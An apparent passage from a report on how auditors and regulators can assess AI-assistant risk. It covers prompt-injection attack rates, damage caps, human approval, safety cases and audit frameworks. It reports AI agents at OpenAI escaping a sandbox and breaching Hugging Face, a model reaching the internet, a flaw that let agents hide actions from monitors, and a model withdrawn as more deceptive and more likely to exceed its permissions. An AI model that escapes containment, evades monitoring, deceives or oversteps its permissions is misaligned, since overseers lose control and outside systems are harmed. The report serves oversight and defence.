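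Attackers can also bypass the camera and feed a fake video directly into the software. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the current guidelines contain new requirements for detecting this, and that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has updated its criteria to match. A low error rate in tests that used only masks would not show whether a system can detect injected video.

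### Cryptography and the attack on HAWK

Cryptographic controls have failure rates too, but these are too small to measure. NIST's FIPS 203, a 2024 standard, describes how two computers can agree on a secret key in a way that should resist attacks by quantum computers. The two computers can end up with different keys even if nobody interferes. For the middle of the standard's three settings, NIST gives a calculated probability of 2^−164.8 for this failure, which is less than one in 10⁴⁹.

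An attacker can also try to guess a key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so even a billion billion guesses would have less than one chance in 10²⁰ of finding it. Repeated attempts make a 0.1% failure rate dangerous in an AI assistant, but they barely help an attacker guess a key.

These odds assume that the attacker has no better method than guessing. A digital signature, for example, shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Designers of signature schemes often prove that forging a signature would require solving a mathematical problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. The main evidence is that experts have tried for years to find a fast solution and failed. Regulators who require encryption therefore already accept a control whose security rests on an unproved assumption.

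A record of surviving expert review can mislead. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of review when Anthropic published an attack on July 28, 2026, that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026).

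Cryptographers measure strength in bits. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts the work by far more than half. A million computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need about 10¹⁶ years to try every 128-bit key but only about five hours to try every 64-bit key.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody had deployed the scheme, so no user lost anything. In that sense the review process did its job of exposing weak candidates before anyone depends on them. But the attack makes two years of review look like weaker evidence, because the review had not included an attacker of this kind. An auditor should now ask when experts last attacked a scheme and with what tools, as well as how long they have been attacking it.

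The episode does not help a company that wants its auditor to tolerate prompt injection. Cryptographers accept an assumption while nobody knows a practical way to break it, and HAWK's designers gave up their scheme as soon as someone found a large enough shortcut. Attackers already know practical ways to mislead language models, so the company with the email assistant would be asking its auditor to accept a control that a cryptographer would call broken because it sometimes fails against published attacks.

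### Waymo and the California freeways

A good measured rate does not always satisfy a regulator, even in a field without attackers. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It had found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers in its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

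The company's figure and the state's decision can both be right, because an average over 270 million miles can hide very poor performance in a rare situation. If one mile in a million involved a closed freeway, and the cars mishandled every closure, there would be only 270 of these mistakes, and the injury figures would include only those in which someone got hurt. When several cars make the same mistake, that also suggests a fault in the software they share.

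California also does not appear to have agreed in advance on a crash rate that would let Waymo stay on the freeways. Waymo's statistic was strong, but it did not measure whether the cars obeyed a closure. The state withdrew permission only for freeways, where the cars had failed, and did not reject the company's evidence altogether. A week later, Waymo's cars were still driving on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

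A company with an AI assistant should expect similar treatment. If the assistant sends one patient's file to a thief, a regulator may order the company to disconnect the assistant from patient files, even if its average error rate over the previous ten million emails was very low.

### When an error rate is enough

In practice, regulators sometimes accept an error rate instead of proof. These cases are too few and varied to establish a rule about when they do, but they suggest some conditions.

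| Case | Who set the number | Does the number assume an attacker? | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in China | National standards bodies | No; a separate duty to monitor covers attacks | One bad answer usually reaches one user |
| Acne prescriptions in Utah | The state, in an agreement with the company | No | The app can choose only from a short list of creams and gels |
| Eye-disease software | The trial's plan, which the FDA assessed | No | The clinic repeats the test a year later |
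| Face login | NIST | One number covers strangers and another covers fakes | The thief also needs the owner's device |
| Cryptography | NIST | Yes | Very little, so the chance of a break must be negligible |
| Waymo | Nobody, in advance | No | The state can restrict where the cars drive |

An error rate is more informative when the task is narrow. Photographs of the eye vary much less than questions to a chatbot, so testing 900 patients can show more about an eye test than asking 1,000 questions can about a chatbot. China's standard sets a numerical threshold for a very broad task, so the result is harder to interpret.

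Setting the threshold beforehand prevents a company from choosing a pass mark that its product has already met. It also protects the company, because a regulator that agreed to 95% will find it awkward to demand 99% after the results arrive. Monitoring is necessary because the product and its users change and, for security controls, so do the attackers. Utah, China and NIST require some form of continuing checks or renewed testing.

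The amount of harm an error can do appears to matter most when someone is trying to cause one. NIST could tolerate a 15% acceptance rate for fakes in its draft because a successful fake is useless without the owner's phone. Cryptography is the exception, since a broken scheme could expose millions of messages at once, and users accept that risk only because no known attack has a realistic chance of success.

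The company with the email assistant could meet most of these conditions. It could restrict the assistant to questions about deliveries, agree on a maximum leak rate with its auditor and log every message. But an assistant that can open any file and write to anyone has no limit on the harm it can do. Even the lowest attack success rates measured on language models, around 0.1% for a single attempt, are far above the cryptographic range. A regulator who followed these precedents might well accept a measured rate for accidental leaks, but for attacks would probably want to know how much a successful attacker could take.

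## Limiting damage and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

A company can often say how much a successful attacker could take from its email assistant, even if it cannot say how often attacks will succeed. Ordinary software can limit the damage no matter what the model writes. Some risk always remains within that limit, so the company also needs to argue that this risk is acceptable and have someone independent check the argument.

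### Limits on damage

The simplest way to limit damage is to give the assistant few privileges. If it can open only the file of the customer it is dealing with, an attacker who controls it cannot open other customers' files. Making actions reversible also helps. The assistant can move a message to a folder instead of deleting it, and the mail server can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that someone can stop them, though this only works if someone checks the messages in that time.

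Spending caps are the easiest limit to put a number on. Suppose the software pays refunds of up to $50 without approval, but no more than $1,000 a day in total. Then

worst loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

If a clerk checks the payments every Friday, an attacker with complete control of the model could take at most $7,000, regardless of the model's failure rate. The cap has to apply to the total, because an attacker limited only to $50 per refund could ask for a thousand refunds of $49.

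An auditor can test a payment cap like any other automated control, by trying a payment just below it and one just above it and checking who can change the setting. This shows how much the company could lose, but not how likely the loss is. Caps work better for money than for information. A cap of ten files a day limits the number of customers affected, but even one file could do serious harm if it describes a secret merger.

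Logs can help people notice an incident sooner, but they do not limit damage by themselves. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the monitored models use.

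Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two results for OpenAI's new system. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through it, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face. The replay is weak evidence, because OpenAI already knew what kind of incident the system had to catch. The second result comes from a new incident in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

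Fifteen minutes is quick for an intrusion that takes a day to develop, but an email assistant can send a file in a second, so monitoring would not stop the first file from being sent.

A log can also be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An auditor who relies on a log should therefore carry out some actions through the assistant and check that the log records them all. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also recommends storing records so that nobody can alter them later, for example in write-once storage.

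### Human approval

Many companies rely on a person to approve anything the software cannot show to be safe. That person has to notice when the AI is wrong, and recent evidence suggests that people do so only some of the time.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan received six written cases with diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received correct suggestions. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. The doctors therefore resisted many of the errors, but training did not make them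 reliable. The trial was small and used written cases, so it does not give a rate that an auditor could apply to an office.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure does not show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a person who approves everything without reading will be right 99.9% of the time. A company therefore cannot tell from its approval log whether the people approving requests would catch an attack.

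The log can, however, show some bad reviewing. A supervisor who makes 300 approvals in an eight-hour day has an average of 96 seconds for each. If the typical approval took two seconds, the supervisor probably wasn't reading the attachments.

Airports use a better method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. A company could likewise plant harmful requests among the real ones that supervisors review. If supervisors approved six of 60 planted requests, the true approval rate for similar requests could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. While a signature is evidence only that someone approved a message, an auditor could use these results to estimate how often supervisors reject harmful requests like the planted ones.

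The company can make the supervisor's job easier. A supervisor who sees "this address has never received mail about Acme" is more likely to stop a thief than one who sees only "approve message?" Asking for approval less often, as designs such as CaMeL allow, should also help.

### A safety case for the email assistant

None of these measures is enough alone, so a company needs a way to show how they work together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators have to explain what could go wrong and why their precautions are sufficient, rather than only follow a list of rules.

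A safety case starts with a claim specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. For the email assistant, the claim might be that over the next year attackers who write to the assistant will obtain no more than 25 customers' files on average (an invented figure). The company's board would have to set that limit, preferably after consulting its regulator. The claim rests on sub-claims, each with its own evidence.

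| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a customer's file goes only to that customer's listed contacts, unless an employee approves an exception. Each exception covers one file, and the software allows ten a day. | A machine-checked proof about the software that sends messages | The contact list may be out of date, or data may leave by a route that the proof does not cover |
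| Few attack emails lead an employee to approve a harmful exception | Testers sent 600 attack emails. Sixty led to a request for approval, and employees approved six. | Real attackers may be more skilled than the testers |
| The company notices a harmful exception on the day it happens and stops the attack | Staff staged 40 harmful exceptions, and monitoring caught 38 | The staged exceptions may have been easier to spot than real ones |

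At 95% confidence, six successes in 600 attempts put the attack rate below about 2%, and two misses in 40 put the monitoring system's miss rate below about 15%. Suppose the company expects 100 attack emails a year. At most about two would then succeed, on average. Each successful attacker could take ten files a day, and if monitoring has an 85% chance of noticing on each day, the attack lasts 1/0.85, or about 1.2 days, on average. The expected loss is therefore at most

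100 × 0.02 × 10 / 0.85 ≈ 24 files a year

which is just within the limit. Since each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the company can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

The company needs all three kinds of evidence. Without the proof, an attacker might get around the daily limit. Without the attack test, the company would have to assume that all 100 attacks succeed, for a loss of nearly 1,200 files. Without monitoring, one successful attacker could take ten files every day for the rest of the year. The testers were also right to test the assistant and the employees together. If they had measured each separately and multiplied the rates, they would have assumed that an email that succeeds against the assistant is no more likely than any other to fool an employee.

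Writing the argument down also exposes its weakest step, the assumption that each day brings an independent chance of detecting an attack. If monitoring misses an attack because the exceptions look ordinary, it will probably miss them the next day too. If 15% of successful attacks went unnoticed until the end of the year, and each ran for six months on average, the expected loss from those attacks alone would be more than 500 files.

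The company could deal with this by phoning the customer, on a number it already has, within a week of each exception. If the calls always worked, an attack that monitoring missed would last at most seven days. The expected loss would then be about 38 files. That is still above the limit, so the company would also have to cut the daily cap from ten exceptions to five. Writing the safety case would then have led the company to change its design, which is a better sign than merely describing the existing one.

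An auditor who checked all this could conclude that the claim follows from the evidence if certain assumptions hold, but not that attackers will take fewer than 25 files. The auditor could list those assumptions, and the list should include conditions that would invalidate the case, such as a new version of the model, more than 100 attack emails in a year, or the discovery of another way for data to leave.

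### Safety cases at AISI and OpenAI

This method is fairly new for the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that safety cases are one way to do so. By "safe enough" it means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. The paper does not apply the idea to companies that build products on somebody else's model, such as the company with the email assistant, but they could use the same method.

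Britain's AISI said in August 2024 that it planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. That year, its researchers and others published a template for the simplest kind of safety case, which argues that a model is unable to do serious harm, for instance because it fails at the steps of a cyberattack. Such an argument is easy to check but stops holding as models improve. After GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every attempt, OpenAI could hardly argue that the model was unable to carry out a cyberattack.

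Another sketch is closer to the email assistant's problem. Korbak and colleagues (2025), who include AISI researchers, argue in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* that a developer might show that an AI agent working inside the company will not leak confidential information, even if the model tries to. A team of testers deliberately builds models that attempt to steal data in a copy of the working environment. The case then depends on three claims:

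- The testers brought out the model's full ability to steal data.
- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
- The developer was cautious when it used the test results to predict the probability of a leak.

An auditor would have to check much the same claims here as for the email assistant, although the attacker is the model rather than a stranger. The claim about real use may be the hardest to support, because the test environment is only a copy of the real one.

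OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on September 28, 2026. They cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier training run of this kind continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because developers cannot yet make them as rigorous for AI as engineers do for aviation or nuclear power. By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and then to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

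A customer's auditor can conclude less from this safety case than the name suggests. A sound argument that a model will not escape during training would be no evidence about what a stranger's email can make the model do in a finished product. Under the guidelines, OpenAI's internal overseers and auditors can examine the safety case, but a customer's auditor would need to obtain it or rely on their review.

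### The Nimrod Review and the problem of motivated authors

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to show that the system is safe, so they look for evidence that it is and may stop looking when the document seems complete. The engineer Nancy Leveson has made this objection for years, and the standard example is a British military aircraft.

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

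The safety case should have revealed the danger, because it was meant to examine places where fuel and heat could meet. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards it had identified unresolved and did not make this clear to the ministry. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser reviewing the work, for failing to do its job properly.

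Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "risk cases", to remind authors that they were looking for danger. He wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk, and written by the people who operated the equipment rather than by consultants paid for thick reports. Having operators write them suits the email assistant, because the employee who handles approvals probably knows more than a consultant about how approvals fail.

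OpenAI's guidelines require another member of the team to write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The people responsible for the training run must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem might invalidate the case.

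A required dissent makes bad news harder to ignore, but the dissenter, like whoever holds the veto, still works for the company and may hope for a promotion. Outside auditors help, as long as they do more than QinetiQ did. A safety review that never delays or stops anything would be hard to distinguish from the Nimrod paperwork. There is some evidence that OpenAI can reach an unwelcome conclusion, since in September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions.

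The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that the guidelines work by listing risks and so omit any that nobody thought of. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, argues that the underlying problem is the companies' culture rather than particular rules or laws, in an essay that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

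This is close to what Haddon-Cave found. An auditor cannot measure culture directly, but can look for its effects. The company should be able to show earlier drafts of its safety case, the tests that went badly and what it changed as a result. For the email assistant, the auditor would want to see the version with ten exceptions a day and the objection that brought the number down to five. If the first draft and the final version make the same argument and reach the same conclusion, the auditor should ask who tried to prove it wrong.

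### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Many companies will find it easier to get a certificate than to write a safety case. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, was the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Legara's *What boards should demand from AI* distinguishes auditing a company's AI management practices against this standard from auditing whether a particular model performs within approved limits.

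To get a certificate, a company has to set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. The standard lists 38 controls in an annex, and a company can leave some out if it explains why. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter visit from the certifier each year.

An auditor who sees a valid certificate can conclude that an outside body found a working system for managing AI in the parts of the company the certificate covers. The standard sets no maximum leak rate, and certification does not require the certifier to attack the assistant. A company could identify prompt injection as a risk, decide to accept it, record the decision properly and still receive its certificate. The auditor should ask for the risk assessment behind the certificate, which would show whether the company considered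 the threat and what it did about it.

Legara notes that auditors' knowledge of AI is still uneven across the profession. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out the competence certifiers need.

A company that wants a conclusion about a specific claim can instead hire an accountant under ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining matters other than past financial accounts. The accountant can give reasonable assurance, as in a financial audit, or limited assurance, which takes less work. A limited-assurance report typically states that nothing came to the accountant's attention to suggest that the claim was wrong. This is much weaker than stating that the claim is right, and its value depends on how thoroughly the accountant looked.

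### Four levels of audit for AI developers

Audits of the companies that build the most advanced models need a similar distinction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they have to rely on the company's own claims.

| Level | Time and access | An example of what the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
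|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through its ordinary interface, plus some internal documents | In three weeks of tests, the auditor found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's workings, safety cases and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
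| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | The company has run no large training run in secret | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

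Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the leading developers soon. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Even AAL-4 would not provide an absolute guarantee.

The levels are useful because readers can see from them how limited each conclusion is. A customer who sees only the word "audited" cannot tell whether the auditors reported "we found no evidence" after three weeks or "we reproduced the tests". At AAL-2, auditors would also check statistically that the model they examined is the one customers are using, which a company that rents a model can rarely do by itself.

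Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and they want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They contrast this with a PDF that goes out of date. The company with the email assistant should want the same from its own auditor. An audit of the model's developer would not show how the company had connected the model to its files, and that connection determines how much an attacker can take.

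Auditor independence is harder to arrange because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. At AAL-3, someone other than the company under audit would have to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise the auditors of AI developers.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the company, that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review is therefore evidence that the vulnerabilities existed, but only another test would show that the fixes work.

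In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This resembles the access that AAL-3 would require, but the value of that access as evidence will depend on what the evaluators may examine and publish.

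### The White House Accord

Outside auditors are now part of an agreement with the US government. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The single page sets out four layers of oversight:

1. Each company monitors its models in training and in use for dangers such as cyberattacks, and keeps them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
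2. An internal team checks that these controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The structure resembles that of financial reporting, where internal controls, outside auditors and a board's audit committee check each other, but the Accord has no equivalent of AS 2201. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

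The companies agreed only on December 3 to hire auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they will also form the internal team by December 31 and aim for the board committee to meet by January 31 to review compliance. An auditor hired on December 31 would start work a month before the minimum standards were due.

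Until those standards exist, an auditor can report whether a company's controls do what the company intended, but not whether that is enough. A company that sets itself an easy target and one that sets a hard target could both receive a clean report. To compare the reports, a customer needs to know what standard each audit used, how long it lasted and what access the auditor had. The Accord's mention of unintended access to other systems concerns what a model does to outsiders, so even a very thorough audit might not test whether a stranger's email can make a customer's own assistant act against the customer.

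### US bank guidance on model risk

US regulators publish guidance for banks on the risks of mathematical models, but a footnote in the current version excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Three agencies issued this version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), on April 17 to replace guidance from 2011.

The guidance applies to methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, such as a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay. It also excludes deterministic, rule-based software. If a bank used the email assistant, the guidance would cover neither the language model nor the rule-based filter on its outgoing mail.

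The principles would still be useful to the bank. The agencies recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with enough standing in the bank to get things changed. OpenAI's dissent and veto rules have a similar purpose. The agencies also expect banks to examine models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code secret, and to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes. If a bank has to use a model before anyone has validated it, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. They accept that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, so they do not ask for proof even for the simpler models the guidance covers.

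An examiner can conclude little from a bank's statement that its AI assistant follows this guidance, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. For tools outside the guidance, the footnote leaves the bank to decide on appropriate controls through its own risk management. The bank therefore has to supply the argument as well as the evidence, and could do so with a safety case.

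The agencies may yet give banks more direction. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative models and agents.
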